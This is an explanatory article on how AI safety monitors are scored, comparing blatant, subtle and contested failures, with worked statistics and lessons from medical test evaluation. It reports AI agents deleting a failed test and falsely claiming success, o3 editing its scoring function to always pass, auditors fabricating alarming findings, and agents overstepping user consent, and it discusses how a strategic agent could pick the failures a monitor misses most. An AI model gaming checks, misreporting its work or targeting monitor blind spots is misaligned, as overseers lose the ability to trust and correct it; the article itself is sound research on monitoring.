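# Scoring AI Safety Monitors on Blatant, Subtle and Contested Failures

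## How easy failures raise a monitor's score

An AI safety monitor is an AI system that reads the output or actions of another AI system and flags failures. Monitors are needed mostly because AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor or a browser, produce far more text than people can read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts how the evaluation organisation METR investigated one incident with about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to hand much of the reading to other models. The companies that build the most capable models now do this routinely. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes on a model's internal activations, followed by a model that reviews what agents do, agents that investigate, and finally human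 responders.

An agent monitor reads the record of an agent at work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives an everyday case in which a coding agent, asked to update a set of software tests, deleted one that it had failed to convert and then announced "Integration Tests Converted". A monitor reading the transcript should flag the mismatch. A guard model has the narrower job of classifying prompts or responses as safe or harmful. If someone asks a chatbot for help tracking a former partner's phone, the guard model should flag the request before the chatbot answers. A critic points out errors in an answer, a proof or a program. For example, it might object that a function for averaging a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty. Some critics, like the AI judges in *AJ-Bench* (2026), also use tools to gather evidence, though these judges sometimes retrieved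 the right evidence and then reasoned badly from it.

People usually judge a monitor by its score on a test set, which depends on both the monitor and the failures the testers included. If most of those failures are blatant, meaning that almost any competent check would flag them, nearly every monitor will score well.

### Catch rate, false-alarm rate, precision and AUROC

To score a monitor, testers need a reference label for each case, which is the verdict that counts as the truth. The catch rate is the share of real failures that the monitor flags. Other fields know it as recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate, and the remainder is the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that the monitor flags. With TP for failures that the monitor flags, FN for failures that it misses, FP for innocent cases that it flags and TN for innocent cases that it lets pass:

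$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a program that flags everything catches every failure. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) calculated that this policy would get an F1 score, a common average of precision and catch rate, of 0.690 on R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 agent records of which 52.7% are labeled "unsafe". Five models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. The policy's score depends only on the share of records labeled unsafe. If that share is π, the policy has precision π and catch rate 1, so its F1 is 2π/(1+π). On a benchmark with 90% unsafe records, it would score 0.95.

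Real monitors show a milder version of the same trade-off. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of cases, each with one instance of misbehaviour and one benign response to the same request. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates (correlation −0.54). Testers therefore often set a ceiling on false alarms and report the catch rate under it. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports results for a recent guard model at two such ceilings. With at most 5% of safe items flagged, the model caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. Raising the ceiling to 10%, which changed only the model's threshold, increased these figures to 88.6% and 97.5%.

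Precision, the share of a monitor's flags that point to real failures, depends heavily on how common failures are. If a monitor has a 90% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, about 95% of its flags are correct on a test set that is half failures. In 10,000 sessions of which 2% contain a failure, the same monitor flags 180 of the 200 failures and 490 of the 9,800 sessions without one, so its precision drops to 27%. That 2% is roughly the rate at which Zhang found severe cases of each of two behaviours in 8,600 real coding sessions.

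AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. Many monitors produce a suspicion score as well as a verdict, and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen innocent case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC still depends on the mix of failures, because the randomly chosen failure comes from whatever set the testers assembled.

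### Three meanings of "hard"

People use "hard" for at least three different properties of a case, and what helps with one does little for the others. Asking for harder failures, the natural response to a test full of blatant ones, is therefore ambiguous.

A subtle failure is hard to detect but clear once someone has examined it fully. An example is a one-line security hole in a change of several thousand lines, which nobody disputes after a reviewer has pointed to it. Among the categories Yang and colleagues studied, monitors missed the fewest violations of explicit safety rules and permissions. Miss rates stayed high for sycophancy and bias, where a cue in the prompt had steered the model to a wrong answer and the evidence was scattered through the text. Subtle failures call for better detection, through a stronger monitor, more context or more time per transcript.

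A case is contested when informed reviewers disagree about whether there is a failure at all. Suppose an agent told to get a build working switches off an unreliable test and mentions this in the last line of its summary. Some engineers would object, and others would call it ordinary practice. A stronger monitor can't fix this because there is no agreed verdict to match, so contested cases need clearer rules or a scoring method that records the disagreement. The labels in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) had a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance, and that subjectivity alone might account for the measured gap between a stronger and a weaker guard.

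A rare failure can be easy to see. An agent that wipes a company's customer database, for example, has done something very unusual and very obvious. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months and no real conversation set off the highest-severity alert, though the monitor may have missed some failures. Testing a monitor on rare failures requires more cases, either from longer observation or from seeded failures, which testers plant on purpose. If a monitor catches 70% of 20 examples, the standard error is about 10 percentage points; with 100 examples, it is about 4.6.

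Testers who build a "hard" subset from the cases that most monitors get wrong will collect contested cases and labelling mistakes along with subtle failures. For specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in its task, Yang and colleagues guarded against this by counting a response as misbehaviour only when two experts both said it was. This rule excludes most contested cases, but it may also exclude the subtlest failures when one expert misses them.

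### How the mix sets the total

Suppose testers sort the failures in a test into strata, groups of similar difficulty, and score each one separately. Let $w_k$ be the share of all failures that fall in stratum $k$ and $c_k$ the monitor's catch rate there. Then

$$\text{overall catch rate} = \sum_k w_k\, c_k$$

The formula follows exactly from adding up the monitor's catches in each stratum and dividing by the total number of failures. A monitor's developer can raise the overall catch rate by changing either the catch rates within strata, which describe the monitor, or the strata's shares of the failures, which describe the test set.

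Consider a test with 900 blatant failures and 100 subtle ones, and two monitors with the same false-alarm rate. (Without that condition the comparison would be unfair, since one of them might catch more simply by flagging more.)

| | Failures | Monitor A catches | Monitor B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 900 | 891 (99%) | 810 (90%) |
| Subtle | 100 | 20 (20%) | 70 (70%) |
| All failures | 1,000 | 911 (91.1%) | 880 (88.0%) |
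| Equal weight on the two strata | | 59.5% | 80.0% |

Monitor A has the higher overall catch rate even though it misses four in five subtle failures. Blatant failures carry nine-tenths of the weight, so A's 9-point lead on them adds 8.1 points to its overall lead. B's 50-point lead on subtle failures, which carry the other tenth, offsets only 5 of those points. A monitor that caught every blatant failure and no subtle ones would score 90% and still beat B. If both kinds of failure had equal weight, B would win by more than 20 points.

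If $s$ is the share of failures that are subtle, A's overall catch rate is $0.99 - 0.79s$ and B's is $0.90 - 0.20s$. The two are equal when $0.09 = 0.59s$, so $s$ is about 15.3%, and B leads at any higher share. If the testers keep the 900 blatant failures and add subtle ones of the same kind, the monitors tie when the set has 162 subtle failures. One more puts B ahead, although neither monitor has changed.

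Something similar happens with real benchmarks, though by smaller margins. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as detectors of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring signal without doing the intended task. On the pooled set of about 5,000 cases from six datasets, Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest AUROC, at 0.962 against 0.960 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. With each dataset weighted equally, Gemini led by 0.951 to 0.943. These gaps are too small to show that either model is better, but they show that the top place on a leaderboard can depend on how the datasets are weighted. The differences between strata were much larger. For the four strongest models that covered all six datasets, catch rates were 25 to 28 points lower on the two datasets of long, tool-using transcripts than on the rest. It is unclear how much of that drop is due to subtlety,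 because the tasks, transcript lengths and labeling methods also differed.

If every failure is compared with the same pool of innocent cases, the identity above also holds for pooled AUROC, with each stratum's AUROC in place of its catch rate. If the failures and innocent cases both come from several datasets, pooled AUROC includes comparisons between a failure from one dataset and an innocent case from another. Many of those pairs can be easy to tell apart for reasons unrelated to spotting misconduct within a given task, so Quan and colleagues also reported the per-dataset average.

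The most blatant failures raise every monitor's score by the same amount, so they make monitors look better overall without changing the differences between them. METR (2025) built a set of agent transcripts on which the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of misbehaviour at a 5% false-alarm rate, and warned that the examples it produced by prompting agents to misbehave were often obvious. Hall and Thompson reran the test with newer models and describe one transcript in which OpenAI's o3 edited the function that measured its performance so that it would always pass, and explained this in its reasoning. Every model they asked to review the transcript flagged it.

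### What people use the scores for

Whether such a case deserves credit depends partly on what the score is for. One use is in deployment decisions, where METR (2026) suggests that measurements of monitoring performance could inform how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs for safe use. Even within this use, how well a monitor must perform depends on its purpose. Hall and Thompson judged the auditors they tested extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not a feasible approach where catching nearly every instance is very important.

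People also use scores to compare monitors, but cases that every candidate catches don't help distinguish them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the related point that as a test of AI ability ages and its easy items leak into training data, much of the valid signal comes from the few items that remain difficult.

Developers also train models on scores, and the models can learn to exploit the scores' flaws. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to interrogate other models for hidden misbehaviour. Under simple rewards, including one for how concerning the findings were, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established. A reward based on comparing pairs of investigations was more robust, but keeping false alarms low also required including target models with no hidden misbehaviour.

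The last use is assuring outsiders. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls for independent evaluators inside AI companies to test, among other claims, whether monitors would detect an agent running outside the developer's control. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* likewise puts internal agent monitoring among the first areas that outside assessors should cover. Outsiders can learn little from the published figures. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, and GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* replies that this "tells us little if employees only catch obvious cases of misbehavior". In the terms of the identity, the figure is a perfect catch rate in what may be the easiest stratum, and it doesn't show how large the other strata are.

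There are four main views on how to credit easy catches. The first is that each kind of failure should count in proportion to how often it will occur in use, so A deserves its win if nine failures in ten really are blatant. The second is that the score should be weighted toward hard failures, whatever their share of the total. The third is that a catch should count only if a baseline filter, such as a keyword list or a small model, would have missed it. The fourth is that testers should not mark a monitor right or wrong on contested cases, where informed reviewers disagree.

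Some of the disagreement among these views is about values, such as how much worse a missed sabotage attempt is than a missed rude reply. The rest is about facts: whether monitors that catch blatant failures also tend to catch subtle ones, whether anyone can count the failures that every check missed, and whether the hard cases that testers build resemble those that occur in use.

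## The case for scoring monitors on the failures they meet in use

A coding agent that wipes a database does the same damage whether or not the command is easy to spot. On the first view, which counts each kind of failure in proportion to how often it occurs, a monitor's score should therefore measure the harm it prevents.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reason to doubt that people would stop blatant failures without a monitor. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and auto mode is a monitor that reviews the agent's riskier commands before they run, a job that users otherwise do by answering permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The monitor blocked 937 of the same commands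 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught just 6 that the monitor let through. The testers' rejection rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own files. But real users approve 97% of permission prompts. Although most of those commands are probably harmless, a rate that high suggests that many people approve them without reading, which can let even obvious failures through.

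### Expected loss avoided

The score that follows from this view is the expected loss that a monitor avoids, minus the cost of its false alarms. Let $\pi$ be the share of all cases that are failures, and let $w_k$ and $c_k$ be, as before, stratum $k$'s share of the failures and the monitor's catch rate there. Let $L_k$ be the average loss that one catch in that stratum prevents, $a$ the false-alarm rate and $C$ the cost of one false alarm. Then the average loss avoided per case is

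$$V = \pi \sum_k w_k L_k c_k \;-\; (1-\pi)\,a\,C$$

If all failures are equally harmful and two monitors have the same false-alarm rate, $V$ ranks them in the same order as their overall catch rates on a representative test set. The ordinary score is therefore a special case of expected loss. If some failures do more harm than others, the ranking can change even when the mix of failures stays the same. In the opening example, monitor A beat B by catching more of the blatant failures, but B ranks higher if a subtle failure does more than 1.62 times as much harm as a blatant one.

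$L_k$ is the loss that catching a failure prevents, which may be less than the loss the failure causes. A monitor that blocks a command before it runs prevents all the damage, but one that reads the transcript the next morning may only help someone restore a backup.

Figures in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* for an earlier version of the same monitor show how the false-alarm term works. The monitor has a fast yes-or-no filter that errs toward blocking and a slower second stage that reasons about whatever the filter flags. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real commands and other tool calls from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the failures and flagged 8.5% of the innocent calls. With the second stage added, the monitor missed 17% of the failures and flagged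 0.4% of the innocent calls.

Suppose one call in 1,000 is a failure. In 100,000 calls, the filter alone would catch about 93 of the 100 failures and raise about 8,490 false alarms. The two stages together would catch 83 and raise about 400. Adding the second stage therefore means missing about 10 more failures but avoiding about 8,090 false alarms, which is worthwhile unless one missed failure is worse than about 780 false alarms. If failures are ten times rarer, that number rises to about 7,800.

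The harm from a false alarm, $C$, isn't constant. Anthropic puts it at a single retry, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. If that were the only harm, the filter with more false alarms might well be the better choice, since preventing the loss of a database justifies a great many retries. But Claude Code stops and hands control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, false alarms alone would bring a session to twenty blocks after about 235 calls; at 0.4%, it would take about 5,000. A user who takes over at that point is likely to approve nearly everything, so frequent false alarms can also reduce the number of failures caught.

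The same tests support scoring monitors on real failures. The two-stage monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, a third of its 17% miss rate on the 52 real cases. The real sample is small, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%, but even the lower end is above the synthetic figure. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user's request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Tests made up only of data-leak attempts would have revealed little about this weakness.

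Anthropic later came closer to measuring $V$ directly. It had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, scoring each for severity and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Unrequested harm at that level or above occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment with testers because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Still, it measures how severe the harm was and how often it occurred, which a catch rate on a test set can't do.

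### What medicine learned about easy cases

Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests met the problem of easy cases decades ago. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why many tests had proved valueless after an optimistic introduction into practice. One of the two main problems they found was that the studies had covered too narrow a range of people, both with and without the disease. (The other was that researchers had not kept the test result and the true diagnosis independent of each other.)

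The usual cause is the case-control design, in which researchers recruit patients and healthy controls separately. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe the patients in such studies as "the sickest of the sick" and the controls as the "healthiest of the healthy". Using these patients inflates the catch rate, and using these controls lowers the false-alarm rate. This change in measured accuracy is called the spectrum effect.

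Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why the spectrum effect arises. Doctors diagnose many diseases by drawing a line on a continuum, such as blood sugar for diabetes. Every measurement has some error, so a test mostly misclassifies people close to the line. A study that recruits from the two ends of the continuum includes few such people, so it records few mistakes.

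They illustrate the consequences with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study of 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from its orthopaedic clinic, the test has a catch rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. In the general population, the rates are 72% and 8%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with a cough or sore throat have a bacterial infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time at the study's rates, but 50% of the time at the general population's. A doctor who relied on the study would give antibiotics to many people who didn't need them.

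The choice of innocent cases also matters, because a monitor's false-alarm rate will look too low if they are all quiet, routine sessions. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) discusses a blood test for acute heart failure in emergency patients who were short of breath. Of the 842 patients without acute heart failure, 72 had a chronic heart condition that also raised the blood marker. The false-alarm rate was 24% with these 72 patients included and would have been about 18% without them. A comparable case for a monitor is a transcript in which an agent deletes hundreds of files because the user asked it to.

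Reviews of many studies give an idea of how large the effect is. They usually measure accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines the catch rate $c$ and the false-alarm rate $a$:

$$\text{diagnostic odds ratio} = \frac{c/(1-c)}{a/(1-a)}$$

According to Pavlou and colleagues, Lijmer and colleagues reviewed 184 studies and found that case-control designs overstated a test's odds ratio about threefold compared with cohort designs, which recruit patients and non-patients together. A test that catches 80% of cases with 10% false alarms has an odds ratio of 36. If that ratio were overstated threefold and the false-alarm rate stayed at 10%, the catch rate would appear to be 92%.

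A larger follow-up, *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006), analysed 487 other studies and suggests that most of the bias comes from comparing extreme groups. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had odds ratios 4.9 times as high as those in cohort studies, but there were only five such studies and the 95% interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3. In case-control studies that avoided these extremes, odds ratios were 1.1 times as high as in cohort studies, although that estimate was also imprecise.

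Medicine's remedy was to test on a representative sample of patients. Using only difficult patients would have created the opposite error. Rutjes and colleagues note that a study that excludes clear-cut cases will underestimate accuracy. They also found that odds ratios were only half as high when researchers selected patients by referral for the test instead of by symptoms. They suspect that the most obvious and least likely cases don't get the test, which leaves an unusually difficult group in between. Usher-Smith and colleagues therefore recommend developing and evaluating a test on the population in which doctors will use it.

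Scoring a medical test on the cases it meets in use often means including every eligible patient who arrives. Kohn and colleagues compare studies of a bedside ultrasound scan for blood clots in the leg. Two of the studies recruited whichever patients were convenient, 146 in total, and found a catch rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A third recruited 183 patients in the order they came, and whoever did the scan had to give an answer even when the image was ambiguous. It found a catch rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 11%. The first two studies may have left out ambiguous scans, which would explain much of the gap.

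The spectrum effect doesn't always appear, however. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies of a rapid DNA test, then dropped the four with an overt control group. The catch rate went from 77% to 80% and the false-alarm rate from about 0% to 1%. The odds ratio rose from 213 to 280, whereas the spectrum effect would usually make it fall. With five studies left, the intervals were wide (59% to 92% for the catch rate), so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. The test also hardly ever gave a false alarm in any of the studies, so an overt control group had little room to make that rate look better. The choice of reference label mattered far more. When Ye and colleagues used laboratory culture as the reference, the false-alarm rate rose to 38%, probably because cultures miss many real infections and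 the DNA test's correct positives then count as errors.

Testing a monitor on a mix of agents prompted to misbehave and ordinary, uneventful sessions is like testing a medical diagnostic on only the sickest and healthiest people. The medical evidence gives good reason to expect this to inflate the monitor's score, but the size of the inflation has to be measured, since it ranged from severe to none across medical tests.

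### Testing more hard cases without giving them more weight

A representative score does not require a representative test set. How many cases of each kind testers run is a question of precision, and how much each kind counts in the total is a question of what they want to know. They can run as many subtle cases as they like, provided that they compute the catch rate in each stratum and then combine the strata by their real shares:

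$$\hat{c} = \sum_k w_k\,\hat{c}_k, \qquad \text{variance} = \sum_k \frac{w_k^2\,c_k(1-c_k)}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of test cases in stratum $k$, and a hat marks an estimate. If the cases in each stratum are drawn at random from failures of that kind, the estimate is right on average whatever the $n_k$ are, and they affect only its variance.

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published the rule for dividing a fixed number of tests so that this variance is as small as possible. Each stratum gets tests in proportion to its share multiplied by the standard deviation of a single result there:

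$$n_k \propto w_k\sqrt{c_k(1-c_k)}$$

Monitor A catches 99% of blatant failures, so the result of each further blatant test is nearly certain and adds little information. Results on subtle failures, where A catches 20%, are much less predictable. Tests are best divided in proportion to each type's share of real failures multiplied by the standard deviation of a single test result. That product is 0.9 × 0.0995, or about 0.090, for blatant failures and 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.040, for subtle ones. The best division is therefore about 69% blatant tests and 31% subtle ones, although blatant failures make up 90% of the real mix.

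| 1,000 tests of Monitor A | Blatant | Subtle | Standard error, overall | Standard error, subtle stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as in use | 900 | 100 | 0.50 points | 4.0 points |
| Neyman allocation | 691 | 309 | 0.41 points | 2.3 points |

With Neyman allocation, about 670 tests give the same overall precision as 1,000 tests in the natural proportions, and the testers learn much more about the subtle stratum. But they must not add up the raw catches, because subtle failures are over-represented. In the second row, the raw catches come to about 75%, far below A's real rate of 91.1%.

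Multiplying $w_k$ by $L_k$ extends the rule to expected loss. If a subtle failure causes ten times the loss of a blatant one, about 82% of the tests should be subtle. Someone who holds the first view can therefore build a test set that consists mostly of hard cases, and would disagree with an advocate of hard tests only about how to compute the total.

Neyman's rule depends on catch rates that nobody knows before testing, so evaluators usually need a small pilot run. The best division also differs between monitors. For B, whose results on blatant failures are less predictable, it is about 85% blatant and 15% subtle, so a test set for both monitors has to be a compromise. Neither problem is serious, because a poor division only makes the estimate less precise. Misjudging how common each type of failure is in use is a bigger risk. If subtle failures make up 15% of the real mix instead of 10%,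 A's overall catch rate drops by 4 points, about ten times the standard error in the second row.

### When the mix is unknown or shifts

The strongest objection to this view is that it scores monitors on a future mix of failures that nobody has seen. Before deployment, testers have no real failures to sample, and synthetic ones may not represent them well. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

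Deploying a monitor can change the mix of failures. Suppose developers use A's reports to repair their agent and eliminate 80% of the blatant failures but none of the subtle ones. Of the original 1,000 failures, 180 blatant and 100 subtle ones remain. The subtle share rises from 10% to 36%, and A's overall catch rate falls from 91% to 71%, even though A has not changed and there is much less harm. B, at 83%, would now be the better monitor. Users may also change their habits. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets the agent work alone for longer, and longer tasks may bring failures that were rare when a person had to approve each step. Estimates from past incidents also have the weakness that they mostly include failures somebody caught.

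Defenders of the view can reply by reporting results over a range of failure mixes instead of a single total. Usher-Smith and colleagues do this for medical tests, using simulations to show how the catch rate and false-alarm rate change as a disease becomes more or less common. Results for monitors can also cover a range of severities. If a share $s$ of failures is subtle, and each subtle failure does $r$ times as much harm as a blatant one, B prevents more harm than A whenever $r > 0.18(1-s)/s$, assuming equal false-alarm rates.

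| Share of failures that are subtle | B is the better choice if a subtle failure is at least this many times as harmful |
|---|---|
| 1% | 17.8 |
| 5% | 3.4 |
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.7 |

A company that expects 10% to 20% of failures to be subtle, and thinks those failures are at least twice as harmful, can choose B without estimating either number more precisely. One that expects 1% to 10% can't decide from the table unless it has firmer views about severity, but it knows which quantity to measure next.

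Measuring the mix is feasible for common failures. At the rates Zhang found, 8,600 coding sessions yield about 170 severe cases of each behaviour. If reviewers sorted 170 failures and found that 10% were subtle, the 95% interval would run from about 5% to 15%. The upper end is just below the share at which B overtakes A when all failures are equally harmful. Repeating the count would show whether the mix was shifting. OpenAI already evaluates its monitors by auditing current internal traffic and by testing them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

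Reweighting still assumes that the catch rate within each stratum stays the same. In Usher-Smith and colleagues' simulations, two populations in which 20% of people had the disease gave catch rates of 85% and 98%, because one had many more people close to the diagnostic line. A monitor's catch rate on subtle failures could change in the same way if next year's are harder to spot than this year's. Reweighting could not correct for that, so evaluators would have to collect new cases and test again.

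## The case for weighting the score toward hard failures

A score based on frequency ranks Monitor A above Monitor B. Supporters of the second view, which gives hard failures extra weight, reject that ranking. They argue that blatant failures barely separate good monitors from poor ones, that an AI system trying to escape notice would avoid them, and that the most harmful failures may be subtle. These arguments suit different uses of a score, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

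### Why blatant failures may deserve less weight

An experiment with physics problems shows how blatant failures can hide large differences between monitors. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had eight language models look for errors in 237 step-by-step solutions written by AI models. The final answer was wrong in 83 solutions, and in another 24 it was right but a step in the reasoning was false.

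When the monitors had the correct answer to compare with, a wrong final answer became a blatant failure. Qwen3-32B, a fairly weak model, caught 96.2% of the wrong-answer solutions, and Anthropic's much stronger Fable 5 caught 98.8%. Without the correct answer, Qwen's balanced accuracy was 53% and Fable's was 84%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of innocent cases that a monitor lets pass, and guessing gives 50%.

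Giving the eight monitors the answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 64% to 80%. But it helped them catch errors only in solutions with a wrong final answer, where their catch rate rose by 30 points. On solutions with a hidden error, their catch rate fell by 8 points (95% interval for the change −20 to +3). A program that only compared answers would have had a balanced accuracy of 89% while catching none of the hidden errors. However, there were just 24 hidden errors, and only two of them undermined the argument for the answer.

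Tests of AI models' own safety have a similar problem. On one of the six benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026), 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the prompts. This supports the argument in *The Benchmark Ceiling* for relying on harder items, and it is a good reason to give blatant failures little weight when choosing between monitors. But it doesn't justify giving them little weight when estimating how much harm a monitor prevents, because catching a blatant failure prevents harm even if every candidate monitor catches it.

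The argument about strategic systems matters most for assurance against deliberate sabotage. Today's failures come mostly from careless or overeager agents. An agent that wanted to do damage unnoticed would have no reason to keep to the same mix of failures, and would avoid those that almost any check would flag. A high catch rate on simulated attacks may likewise mean only that the attacks were weak.

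It is less clear whether subtle failures do more harm. A subtle security hole can stay open for months, while people notice a wiped database within minutes. But *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports evidence to the contrary: reviewers who saw only the agents' submitted work missed 6.5% of 505 confirmed reward hacks, but only 0.4% of those with the top rating for effectiveness. The trend across ratings was uneven, the analysis did not adjust for differences between tasks and models, and an effective hack is not necessarily a harmful one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the worst failures are the hardest to see. If harm is the only reason to give hard failures more weight, no new scoring rule is needed, because the expected-loss formula already weights each stratum by the loss that a catch prevents.

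### Scoring the strata

The simplest method is to report each stratum separately, without a total. These scores alone don't show whether A or B is better overall, since each leads in one stratum. Yeadon and colleagues recommend this method for monitors that check reasoning, with separate results for errors that are evident from the final answer and errors that aren't. Testers must still report a false-alarm rate, and readers who need to pick one monitor must decide how much each stratum matters.

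Equal weights produce a single number and, as in the opening example, put B ahead. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that equal weighting across the difficulty scale is the safest choice when one doesn't know where on that scale two systems differ. B trails by 9 points in one stratum and leads by 50 in the other, so equal weights give it a lead of 20.5 points whichever stratum has the large gap. Any unequal weights would give B a smaller lead, or none, if the large gap were in the lighter stratum. With weights of 90% and 10%, B would lead by 44.1 points if the large gap were in the heavier stratum, but it trails by 3.1 because the gap is in the lighter one.

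Sun and colleagues present equal weights as a default for people without prior information, but a company with a year of incident reports has some. The result under equal weights also depends on how testers categorize failures. If they split blatant failures into six categories and leave subtle failures as one, subtle failures get a seventh of the total weight, or 14.3%. That is below the 15.3% at which the two monitors tie, so A again scores higher.

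Scoring only the worst stratum follows from the argument about strategic systems. If an agent can choose any mix of failures $w$, the lowest catch rate it can achieve is

$$\min_{w} \sum_k w_k\, c_k = \min_k c_k$$

because its best choice is to commit only the kind of failure that the monitor catches least. A scores 20% and B scores 70%. An agent that doesn't know the monitor's weakness, or has no opportunity to exploit it, would do worse than this, so the score is a lower bound on the catch rate for any mix of the tested kinds.

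The worst category is often small, which makes a worst-category score noisy. In tests of reward-hacking detectors by Quan and colleagues, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were both least accurate on tampering with the test environment, such as changing a timeout so that a check passes. This category had at most 43 cases. Qwen was right on 72.1% of them and Gemini on 67.4%, a difference of two cases. A worst-category score would rank Qwen higher because of those two cases, although Gemini was more accurate in three of the other four categories.

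Taking the minimum also biases the score downward, since the lowest result is often an unlucky one. If a monitor's true catch rate is 70% in each of ten strata and testers run 20 cases in each, its lowest observed catch rate will average about 54%. And the score depends only on the worst stratum, so a monitor that caught 21% of all failures, blatant and subtle alike, would score higher than A.

To prevent that, testers can require a minimum catch rate on blatant failures and rank the monitors that meet it by their results on subtle ones. The outcome then depends on the minimum. If it is 85%, both monitors qualify and B ranks first, with 70% on subtle failures to A's 20%. If it is 95%, B no longer qualifies, so A ranks first.

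| Method | Monitor A | Monitor B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores (blatant, subtle) | 99%, 20% | 90%, 70% | Neither on both |
| Equal weights | 59.5% | 80% | B |
| Worst stratum | 20% | 70% | B |
| At least 85% on blatant, then subtle | 20% | 70% | B |
| At least 95% on blatant, then subtle | 20% | Fails | A |

Testers should therefore set the minimum before they see any results, based on how many blatant failures the monitor's user can tolerate. They also need enough cases to enforce it. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 95% of blatant failures, they need at least 59 cases with no misses, because a monitor that catches exactly 95% would still catch all 59 about 5% of the time. Even A, which catches 99%, would pass that test only 55% of the time. Allowing one miss in 93 cases gives the same confidence and raises A's chance of passing to 76%.

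### How testers decide which failures are hard

All of these methods need someone to sort failures by difficulty. If people do the sorting, the failures they find hard may not be the ones monitors find hard. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and 17 language models. For each group, they fitted a statistical model to predict the ratings and used the gap between actual and predicted ratings as a sign of how hard a summary was to judge. Across 6,400 pairs of a summary and a quality such as coherence, the correlation between the two groups' difficulty estimates was only 0.09.

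Using only the three expert raters and the larger language models made little difference. Their ratings of quality correlated at 0.69, but the difficulty they had with the ratings still correlated at only 0.09. The language models had particular trouble judging whether a summary was factually consistent with the article, and people had more trouble with coherence. Erratic ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty, and noise in that measure lowers the correlation. Even so, a stratum of failures that people consider subtle could be fairly easy for a monitor to catch. Human ratings are more useful for identifying which failures a human reviewer would overlook.

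Testers can instead define difficulty by a known property of the case, such as the length of the transcript or whether the final answer reveals the error. This definition doesn't depend on any monitor's results, but the property may affect monitors differently. For example, the strongest models that Quan and colleagues tested did worse on long, tool-using transcripts, but GPT-5 Nano was 9 points more accurate on them than on the other data. Testers therefore need to check that catch rates are lower on the cases defined as harder.

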